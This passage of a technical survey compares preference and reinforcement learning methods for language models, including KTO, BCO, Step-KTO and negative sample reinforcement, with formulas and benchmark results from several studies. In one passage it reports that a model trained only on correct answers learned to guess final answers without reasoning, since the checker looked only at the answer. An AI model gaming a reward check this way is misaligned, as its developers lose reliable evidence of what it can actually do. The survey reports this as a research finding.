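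Their second argument concerns raters who disagree. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and 40% prefer B, the best DPO policy with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gave B a hundred times the probability of A, B would remain the more likely answer even though most raters prefer A. A KTO update with equal weights always increases the odds of A. This comparison is less favourable to KTO than it sounds, because it sets DPO's final policy against a single KTO update. DPO's first updates also increase the odds of A, and they stop once the odds have changed by that factor of 58. KTO has no such stopping point, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

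### How much weight the good outputs get

Data with single labels is rarely balanced. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \le \frac{3}{2}$$

where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable outputs. With 100 good outputs and 1,000 bad ones, $\lambda_U$ can stay at 1 and $\lambda_D$ should be between 10 and 15. If both weights were 1, the bad outputs would have ten times the total weight of the good ones. A desirable weight of 10 makes the totals equal, and 15 gives the good outputs one and a half times as much.

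The usual advice for KTO is therefore to restore the influence of good outputs when bad ones outnumber them, whereas Weighted-REINFORCE deliberately gives the bad ones extra weight. In practice, KTO takes its reference point and flattening curve from prospect theory but lets the user decide whether to weight bad outputs more heavily than good ones. KTO's name suggests loss aversion, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the method that way: a thumbs-down should produce a stronger gradient than a thumbs-up. However, the guide gives default weights of 1 and 1, which include no loss aversion.

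Ethayarajh and colleagues found their range by experiment. They suspect it favours good outputs because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. Where avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic replies, they suggest giving bad outputs the larger total weight, but they report no experiment on toxicity.

The best ratio also depends on the data. It was 4:3 in favour of good outputs on a mixture of three data sets of human preferences, and 1:1 on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model. On balanced UltraFeedback data, raising $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 1.33 lowered the score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 45.4, even though 1.33 is within the recommended range. Lowering $\lambda_D$ to 0.5, so that bad outputs counted twice as much as good ones, reduced the score to 30.5.

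Adjusting the weights on good and bad outputs cannot fully make up for missing examples. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) adapted KTO to diffusion language models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They removed growing shares of either the good or the bad outputs, each time reweighting the rest so that the good and bad groups kept equal total weight. Removing good outputs reduced the quality of the model's replies much more than removing bad ones.

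### The original experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO on Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion. For KTO, they split each preference pair into one good and one bad output. GPT-4 judged the trained models' replies against the good examples used for SFT. After SFT, the two methods performed about equally well. Without SFT, KTO did better on all three Llama models, though the difference was significant only at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO without SFT also made replies much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, while KTO kept the length roughly constant.

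Zephyr-β-SFT, a model derived from Mistral-7B, was trained for one pass through UltraFeedback and then tested on several benchmarks, including TyDi QA, which tests question answering in multiple languages. The largest difference was on maths. The last five rows of the table each show the results of changing one feature of KTO.

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
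| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |
| KTO with $z_0$ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 |
| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of $\sigma$ | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 |
| KTO without a reference model, $\lambda_D = 1.75$ | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 |

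KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K and 5.3 points lower on TyDi QA. The GSM8K result is a poor guide to the usual difference between the methods, because it comes from one model and one data set, and DPO had hardly improved on SFT there. The learning rate is unlikely to have favoured KTO, since both methods used DPO's default.

In the run with one output per prompt, which removes every pair and halves the data, KTO still beats DPO on all three benchmarks in the table. This suggests that KTO's advantage doesn't depend on hidden pairs in the preference data set that supplied its examples. A similar run trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant conversations with 72% less data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's replies to the reference replies 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. These differences are within the margin of error. Human judges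 saw a larger gap between the two methods trained on all the data. They preferred KTO's replies to the reference replies 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, over 214 comparisons each.

In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good outputs and kept all the bad ones, so most bad outputs had no good output to pair with. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. Llama-7B trained on this data still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. KTO can work with few good outputs, as long as each is weighted much more heavily than a bad one.

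Replacing KTO's value function with a straight line gives the push on bad outputs a constant strength, as in gradient ascent. The score on BIG-Bench Hard then collapsed to 6.1, although the loss still included the good outputs. With $\log\sigma$, the push is still weak on bad outputs that are already unlikely but, unlike KTO's, it is strong on those that have become too likely. This change removed most of KTO's advantage on GSM8K and all of it on BIG-Bench Hard. These results support leaving the too-likely bad outputs alone, though they don't show that those outputs were mislabelled. On TyDi QA, the $\log\sigma$ version did better than KTO.

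Fixing the reference point at zero had a smaller effect, lowering scores by about four points on the first two benchmarks. Jindal and colleagues found a larger effect in their diffusion model, where they replaced $z_0$ with the average log-ratio of the real outputs in each batch, which can be negative. This raised the model's win rate against its untrained version by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points over using no reference point, depending on the settings.

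### Binary Classifier Optimization

The closest rival to KTO makes the opposite choice about hard examples. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) treats thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a classification problem, with $r = \beta\rho$ as the classifier's score. Its method, BCO, uses the standard classification loss, cross-entropy. In the form given in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025), it is

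$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log\sigma(r-\delta)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[\log\sigma(\delta-r)\big]$$

where $\delta$ is a reference constant. Apart from the reference point, this is the $\log\sigma$ version of KTO. With $\delta = 0$, the term for bad outputs is the NPO loss without its scaling factor.

The link to DPO takes one line of algebra. Let $a = r_w-\delta$ and $b = \delta-r_l$ for a good and a bad output, so that $a+b = r_w-r_l$. Then

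$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1+e^{-a}+e^{-b}+e^{-(a+b)} > 1+e^{-(a+b)}$$

The logarithm of the left side is the BCO loss for the two outputs, and the logarithm of the right side is their DPO loss. The BCO loss is therefore always larger, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss without requiring paired data.

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that, in small classifiers, KTO shrinks the updates wherever the classifier is already confident, while cross-entropy keeps them sizeable. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) counts these sizeable updates as a strength of BCO, since more examples continue to provide a useful gradient.

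BCO also corrects for differences between the prompts whose answers are labelled good and those whose answers are labelled bad. If users mostly rate recipes up and tax advice down, the two sets of labels differ in subject as well as quality. The BCO paper reports better results than the alternatives on real ratings with this kind of mismatch, using two base models, StableLM-2-1.6B and Mistral-7B, and three data sets. These results do not necessarily contradict the poor results of the $\log\sigma$ version in Ethayarajh and colleagues' test, because BCO has a different reference point as well as the correction for prompts, and UltraFeedback's pairs have no such mismatch, since each prompt comes with both a good and a bad answer.

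### Later comparisons with DPO and its variants

Other groups have since used KTO as a baseline for new methods, and their results are less one-sided than the original ones. In *Step-KTO*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition maths for up to three rounds. In each round, the current model wrote eight solutions per problem, a program checked the final answers, and the model then trained on a sample of right and wrong solutions. Every method used the same number of training examples, including IRPO, which is DPO with an added SFT loss on the correct solutions. The starting model solved 53.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500 on the first attempt.

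| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 52.6% | – | – |
| SimPO | 55.8% | – | – |
| Step-DPO | 56.8% | – | – |
| IRPO | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
| KTO | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 55.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% |

After one round, KTO trailed both IRPO and Step-DPO, a version of DPO that compares individual reasoning steps. KTO then kept improving while IRPO declined, but KTO's best score was only 2.4 points above IRPO's best, or 12 problems out of 500. With the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, KTO and IRPO tied at 78.6% after one round. KTO also lowered that model's score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 20.0%, a difference of only two problems out of 30.

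KTO and DPO perform close to equally on programming tasks. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on three models already trained extensively on code. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, KTO solved 64.8% of the short programming tasks in MBPP, compared with 66.4% for both DPO and the model before training. On LiveCodeBench, KTO scored 5.2% and DPO 5.6%. With the 3-billion-parameter version, KTO solved 87.8% of the 164 problems in HumanEval and DPO solved 85.4%, a difference of four problems. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, no two scores differed by more than 0.7 points.

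KTO also lost to EXPO, the newer method proposed in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), on Anthropic-HH. EXPO beat SimPO too, and it doesn't need the extra settings that KTO and SimPO require. These rankings may not hold for other models. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO under identical conditions and found that some rankings reversed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Although KTO and DPO have similar scores, *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025), an algebraic comparison, doesn't list KTO or BCO among the losses equivalent to DPO.

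There is thus no general reason to prefer KTO for data that already comes in pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to work better when the preferences are consistent and contain few errors. KTO's clearest advantage is that it can use labels on single outputs, which DPO cannot.

### Labels for steps and functions

Like GRPO, KTO lowers the probability of the correct steps in a wrong answer along with the faulty ones. But KTO is easy to apply to smaller pieces of an answer because it doesn't need pairs, whereas Step-DPO requires constructing a better version of the same step.

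Step-KTO, by Lin, Jin and colleagues, adds a second KTO loss over the steps of a solution. Each step has its own log-ratio, conditioned on the steps before it, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labels each step as valid or invalid using the reference solution. When a failed solution contains a correct step, the loss on the whole answer pushes that step's probability down and the loss on steps pushes it up. Step-KTO reached 63.2% on MATH-500 after three rounds, compared with 60.6% for KTO. The difference was larger on the 40 problems of the 2023 AMC, with 47.5% for Step-KTO and 35.0% for KTO.

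They also checked how often a correct final answer came from faulty reasoning. Another language model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found at least one wrong step in 27.3% of the starting model's correct solutions. This fell to 21.1% after KTO and 19.9% after Step-KTO, so most of the improvement came from labels on the final answer alone.

Nechnech and colleagues applied the idea to programs, where a computer can check the pieces too. A strong code model splits a known solution into functions and writes tests for each one. The model being trained receives the solution with the function bodies removed and fills them in eight times. To label a function, the researchers insert it into the known solution and run its tests, so errors elsewhere in the model's program cannot affect the result. The table gives the share of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

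| Model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
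| | LiveCodeBench | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

The gains over KTO are at most 1.3 points, though they remained positive across three repetitions with different random seeds. There was little or no difference on easier benchmarks. The function labels identify the source of failures. Replacing the functions that failed their tests with the known solutions repaired 74.9% of the broken programs, whereas replacing the same number of functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

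Much of the benefit came from cases where the two kinds of label disagreed, such as a program that passed all its tests despite containing a faulty function. A label on the whole program cannot penalise that function, because the program as a whole is labelled good. When Nechnech and colleagues left these conflicting labels out, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on BigCodeBench Hard fell to 11.5%, the same as with KTO. *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech* (2025) applies the same idea to single tokens, weighting each by its estimated contribution to the quality of the speech.

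Finer labels are useful only if they are accurate. In a further experiment, Nechnech and colleagues replaced the function tests with labels from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. It agreed with the tests on 94.1% of the failing functions but on only 52.2% of the passing ones, so it labelled nearly half of the working functions as faulty. Training on these labels lowered the scores, most on the two hardest benchmarks. KTO's fading push did not prevent the damage. It can reduce the effect of an occasional wrong label when correctly labelled examples push the model the other way, but here the errors were frequent and nearly all marked working functions as faulty.

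## NSR: reinforcement learning from wrong answers only

Negative sample reinforcement (NSR) is the half of RLVR that updates only on wrong answers. Unlike KTO, which can work with few good outputs but needs some, NSR uses none. Zhu and colleagues found that it still improved a model's accuracy on competition mathematics almost as much as GRPO did.

### Two halves of one objective

With a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, RLVR maximises the probability of answering correctly minus the probability of answering wrongly. Zhu and colleagues write the two parts as separate losses:

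$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) resembles SFT, except that the model writes its own training examples.

The split requires a fixed line between right and wrong outputs. A learned reward model gives graded scores, and training code often subtracts the batch average from them, so the same output can count as good or bad depending on the other outputs in the batch. With rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting the average never flips a reward's sign.

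PSR and NSR look like opposites, but every answer is either correct or wrong, so the two probabilities add up to one. It follows that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}} = 1 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$$

and the two losses have the same gradient. With unlimited samples and very small steps, training only on wrong answers would change the model in exactly the same way as training only on correct ones. The two methods behave differently because real training uses a few samples at a time and takes larger steps.

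Suppose a model can give three answers to a problem: a common correct solution with probability 0.4, a rare correct solution with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Each answer has its own logit, as if it were a single token. The table shows how a step of size 1 on one sample changes the logits.

| Sampled answer | Chance | Which method updates | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong |
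|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.4 | PSR | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Rare correct | 0.1 | PSR | −0.4 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | NSR | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |

PSR and NSR have the same average effect per sample, +0.20, +0.05 and −0.25, when each row is weighted by its probability. But four out of five PSR updates push the rare correct solution down. In a group of eight samples, there is a 43% chance that the rare solution never appears, and PSR then makes the model even less likely to sample it next time. NSR raises both correct solutions every time it acts. This is one way to explain why PSR reduces the variety of a model's answers more than NSR does.

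NSR is at a disadvantage to PSR on hard problems. Suppose a problem has 100 equally likely answers and only one is correct. When the model samples a wrong answer, NSR lowers that answer's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the other 99 by 0.01. The correct answer gains no more than the 98 wrong answers that the model didn't sample. PSR changes nothing on about 99 samples out of 100, and raises the correct answer's logit by 0.99 on the other one. The correct answer's average gain per sample is the same under both methods, but under NSR that gain is tiny compared with the random changes to the other logits.

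This suggests that NSR should work best where the model already succeeds often, and PSR where it rarely does. GRPO adapts to both cases because it gives the rarer outcome in a group the larger advantage. *AGPO* (2026) proposes a different way to combine the two signals. It argues that NSR's updates are noisier without the contrast with correct answers, so pass@1 improves slowly and training may become unstable.

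### The loss as implemented

Training often makes several updates on each batch of sampled answers, so the NSR loss, like GRPO's, uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time:

$$q_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

For a wrong answer of $T$ tokens, the NSR loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\big(-q_t,\ -\text{clip}(q_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(q_t,\ 1-\epsilon)$$

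The clip function keeps its input between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and Zhu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. Only the lower limit has any effect, as the right-hand side shows and *Know What You Know* (2026) also points out. If a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model sampled it, the loss stops pushing it down once its probability falls below 0.40, but keeps pushing it down if other updates make it more likely.

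The limit applies only within one batch. If the model samples the same token again in the next batch, the token's probability can fall from 0.40 to 0.32, and ten such batches would take it from 0.50 to about 0.05. NPO instead always measures change from the original model, so its updates keep weakening as the total change grows.

NSR has no reference model and no KL penalty, because Zhu and colleagues found that it worked better without the penalty. Their PPO and GRPO runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and all the methods used an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.0001. For NSR, they had to switch off the usual normalisation of advantages, because it would have turned every −1 into zero.

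### Which claims about the gradient hold up

Zhu and colleagues make three claims about why NSR preserves what a model knows: it spares tokens that the model is confident about, it moves probability according to the model's existing preferences, and it stops once the errors stop. They derive the first two by differentiating the sampled token's probability, $p_y$, which gives

$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,p_y(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,p_y\,p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

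for a step of size $\eta$. The implemented loss has a different gradient. At the first update on a batch, $q_t$ is 1 and its gradient equals the gradient of the token's *log*-probability. The sampled token's logit then changes by $-\eta(1-p_y)$ and every other logit by $+\eta\,p_i$, as in the earlier four-token example. The factor $p_y$ is missing.

Sampling brings the factor back on average. The model samples token $y$ with probability $p_y$, so over many samples the token's own penalties average $p_y(1-p_y)$ per visit to that position, if all of them come from wrong answers. The published formulas therefore describe a token's average contribution to training, but not the effect of a single sample. The difference is greatest for rare tokens:

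| Token | Probability | Penalty in the published formula | Penalty when the model samples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The claim about confident tokens holds under both formulas, because both contain the factor $1-p_y$. If the model writes "the" with probability 0.99 in the middle of a wrong solution, the token's logit falls by only 0.01. Wrong answers contain plenty of correct grammar and algebra, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the $1-p_y$ factor protects this basic knowledge.

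The same factor also makes NSR slow to correct confident mistakes. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) studies problems on which every attempt fails, and argues that much of NSR's training on them is wasted on wrong answers that the model writes with near certainty. The gradient for these answers is almost zero, so a penalty of −1 hardly changes the model. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens and picks the wrong one with a probability of 0.99. Lowering that probability to 0.50 takes about 50 steps of size 1, whereas it takes less than one step if the probability starts at 0.60.

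The claim about existing preferences also holds, because under both formulas the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their probabilities. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an entropy bonus, another way to keep outputs varied. In the four-token example, an entropy bonus would lower A's logit by 0.26 and raise those of B, C and D by 0.08, 0.13 and 0.06, so C gains more than B although B is almost four times as likely. Penalising A with NSR raises B's logit by 0.30, C's by 0.08 and D's by 0.02. A large entropy bonus can raise nonsense tokens just because they are unlikely, whereas a single NSR step against a likely token mostly raises the next most likely one.

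NSR moves probability from a wrong answer toward whatever the model already prefers among the alternatives, which helps only if that preferred answer is right. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* identified lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO. It is a risk in NSR too, because NSR also penalizes every token of a wrong answer equally, but without directly raising the probability of correct answers as GRPO does.

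The claim that NSR's updates stop once the errors stop doesn't depend on the gradient formula. If the model solves a problem in all eight attempts, NSR has nothing to penalise, whereas PSR would make the model still more certain of all eight solutions. But NSR keeps penalising wrong attempts at a problem the model never masters, for as long as training lasts.

### Why sampling protects rare tokens

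When the model samples a rare token in a wrong answer, NSR's penalty on that token is close to its maximum, as D's 0.98 in the table shows. The published formula suggests only a gentle penalty. NSR seldom pushes rare tokens down because the model seldom writes them.

This matters because of the squeezing effect, in which pushing down a rare token moves probability to the model's most likely token. In DPO or unlearning, the rejected text is fixed, so an unlikely token in it is pushed down on every pass through the data. Under NSR, a token with a probability of 0.00001 is sampled only about once in every 100,000 draws at the same position. In the four-token example, D accounts for less than 4% of the average penalty, while A and B together account for more than 80%. NSR mostly pushes down likely tokens, which spreads probability out.

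The protection is incomplete because answers are long. If the model has a 1% chance of choosing some very unlikely token at each position, a 1,000-token answer will contain about ten of them. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) changed the penalties on selected tokens in wrong answers. Stronger penalties on the least likely fifth of tokens lowered the model's entropy, while stronger penalties on the most likely fifth raised it. Both results fit the squeezing effect.

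### Results on competition mathematics

Zhu and colleagues used the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. The later version of the paper adds Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured pass@k for $k$ up to 256 on three tests. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent.

| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
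|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |

On the first attempt at MATH problems, NSR gained 12.5 points and GRPO 13.1, so penalising wrong answers alone produced about 95% of GRPO's improvement. With more attempts, NSR never fell below the untrained model, but PSR did from four attempts onward and GRPO from 16 onward. This means PSR and GRPO made some problems harder for the model to solve even once.

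This agrees with the three-answer example, where PSR tended to lose the rarer correct solution. The starting model solved 63.2% of MATH problems on the first attempt. If its success rate on the training problems was similarly high, the setting suited NSR.

The AIME results need more caution because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. With 256 attempts, NSR solved 16 problems, GRPO 15 and the untrained model 14. NSR's lead is clearer at 32 attempts, where NSR scored 34.6%, GRPO 32.8% and the untrained model 26.5%. Those averages depend less on a single lucky answer, but they still come from the same 30 problems. PSR had the best first-attempt score on both AIME and AMC23.

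According to the abstract of the later version, NSR improves on the untrained model for every $k$ up to 256, but in the MATH results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it only ties with the untrained model at 128 and 256 attempts. It is still surprising that NSR did not harm the model, since the gradient ascent experiments suggest that training only on what to avoid might cause a collapse.

### Longer training and other models

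Zhu and colleagues report that performance fell noticeably after hundreds of NSR updates, but not with Weighted-REINFORCE, which adds a small amount of PSR. They conclude that NSR's protection of prior knowledge may not be enough for long runs, and suggest that NSR might serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

Tang and colleagues found more serious problems. They ran PSR, NSR and DAPO on three models for 300 steps each, using a larger set of mathematics problems and eight answers per problem. Of these models, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B was also in the original study.

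| Model | PSR alone | NSR alone | Both together (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved | Improved | Improved most |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess without reasoning | Reward fluctuated, and the model eventually wrote garbled text | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse | Improved |

Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NSR only matched DAPO at 32 attempts. The third model is distilled, meaning its developers had already trained it to imitate the long solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Training it on only correct or only wrong answers damaged its reasoning, and the damage grew as training went on. PSR's failure on Qwen3-8B-Base shows that training only on correct answers can also go wrong. The checking program looks only at the final answer, so the model could still earn rewards by skipping the reasoning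 and guessing.

NSR did have some advantages over PSR on the distilled model. The model's entropy stayed high and its answers became longer with NSR, while PSR quickly lowered entropy and shortened the answers. NSR did worse than PSR on the training problems but harmed performance on held-out problems less.

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to the constant movement of probability away from likely tokens. The four-token example shows how this could happen, since pushing down A raised D's probability from 0.020 to 0.022. A token with a probability of one in a million likewise gains a little nearly every time training penalizes a likely one. It loses those gains only if the model samples it in a wrong answer, which may never happen. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, many small gains can add up to a real chance of writing nonsense. Methods that also train on correct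 answers keep pushing the sensible tokens back up.

Differences in setup may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Tang and colleagues used no entropy bonus and divided each batch of 512 into smaller batches of 32, so they made 16 updates before sampling new answers. By the last update, the model was training on answers from a noticeably different policy. Developers also usually sample answers with one program and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers widened this gap, so the answers were less on-policy than they appeared to be.

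Neither explanation accounts for why Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under the same conditions while the distilled model got worse. The distilled model's success rate doesn't explain it either, since the distilled model was the stronger of the two. Tang and colleagues report that it scored 59.4% on the 2024 AIME after GRPO and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 26.4%. NSR may have eroded the careful style of reasoning that the distilled model had learned from another model. It penalises that style whenever it leads to a wrong answer and doesn't reinforce it when the answer is correct.

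### Tasks the model can't yet do

In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether NSR's effect depends on how good the model already is at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics, and separately on logic puzzles from the SynLogic data set. They also tested the models on KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning problems that rely as little as possible on prior knowledge. In its Operation category, the model has to apply newly defined mathematical operations. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

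| Model and test | Before | DAPO | PSR | NSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 67.2 |

On mathematics, NSR worked nearly as well as DAPO for Qwen. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, NSR produced no improvement, while PSR produced a good deal. Wu and colleagues describe this in terms of model-task alignment, meaning how well a model already does on a task, measured by pass@k. They conclude that NSR brings out abilities a model already has but can't teach it an unfamiliar task.

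The same pattern follows from the 100-answer example. When nearly every attempt fails, NSR removes a few of the many wrong answers and learns little about the right one, while PSR can reinforce each rare correct answer. High entropy doesn't help in this situation. Wu and colleagues found that NSR also kept Qwen's entropy higher on the logic puzzles, but the model's accuracy was worse.

Their division into aligned and unaligned tasks isn't perfect. They class mathematics as a weak area for Llama, yet NSR raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, more than PSR did and over two-thirds of DAPO's gain. But Llama started at 32.5% on MATH500, compared with 0.8% on SynLogic. NSR may work even on tasks where a model isn't strong, as long as the model succeeds reasonably often.

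Their version of NSR also differs from the original. It keeps DAPO's settings and leaves out the correct answers. Because of DAPO's filter, it learned mainly from wrong answers in groups that also contained a correct one. Penalising the all-wrong groups as well, as the original NSR does, probably wouldn't have made it work on SynLogic. When the model has almost no chance of solving a problem, the probability of a wrong answer is already close to one, so the gradient of the NSR loss is close to zero on average.

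All-wrong groups are more useful when the problem is merely difficult. A model with a 5% chance of success will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. *Know What You Know* therefore uses NSR only on these groups, where GRPO has no signal, and adjusts the penalty's strength based on the model's entropy. Like ResRL, it combines penalties with training on correct answers, so it doesn't test NSR alone.

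Qwen's results on mathematics are also hard to interpret because Qwen improves under many kinds of training. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B random rewards, its MATH500 score rose from 40.8% to 57.5%. Rewarding wrong answers raised it to 57.0%. Llama's score fell from 32.5% to 26.8% with random rewards and to 26.4% when wrong answers were rewarded. More than half of NSR's 27.9-point gain on Qwen could therefore have come from something other than learning which answers were wrong, though the remaining 11 points suggest that the correctness labels did matter.

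Qwen's training data may also have included MATH500 questions. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen completed 21.2% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama. This casts some doubt on the results of Zhu and colleagues, who relied mainly on Qwen models and mathematics. Wu and colleagues argue that memorisation can't be the whole explanation, since NSR also improved Llama's score on KOR-Bench Operation, where they found no sign of leaked questions.

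### New ability or preserved ability?

On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.9% of the problems within 256 attempts both before and after NSR. Its pass@1 improved because it solved the same share of problems more reliably. If NSR had taught the model to solve problems that were previously out of reach, pass@k should have risen even for large $k$. But this test leaves little room for improvement, and AMC23 leaves none, since the model already solved every problem before training.

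AIME 2025 left more room for improvement, and the model trained with NSR solved two additional problems. This is weak evidence that NSR might extend a model's abilities, though it is the best in the original study. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one about 23% of the time in 256 attempts. Because only the final answer is checked, a model with more varied answers can get more problems right by luck without reasoning any better.

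Tang and colleagues make a stronger case that negative samples help a model discover new reasoning paths. They counted how many short sequences of tokens in each new answer had never appeared in the model's earlier answers. NSR produced the most new sequences, followed by DAPO and then PSR. PSR had the highest share of sequences that had already appeared in correct answers. But garbled text would also score very well on this measure, since a sequence can be new without being useful. The result shows that NSR makes the model try different things, which is necessary for discovery but doesn't prove that the model found new reasoning paths.

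The evidence so far favours the more modest view that NSR makes existing abilities more reliable while preserving the variety that PSR tends to destroy. Zhu and colleagues similarly write that NSR refines existing knowledge "rather than introducing entirely new behaviors". The SynLogic results also support this view. DAPO raised Qwen's score there from 1.5% to 42.6%, so the puzzles were learnable. PSR achieved more than half that gain from correct answers alone, while NSR left the score at 1.5%.

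## How much weight to give wrong answers

Training only on wrong answers can erode abilities that including a few correct answers would have preserved. Most reinforcement learning methods therefore use both, and they differ in how much weight they give each.

### GRPO and Weighted-REINFORCE on the same eight answers

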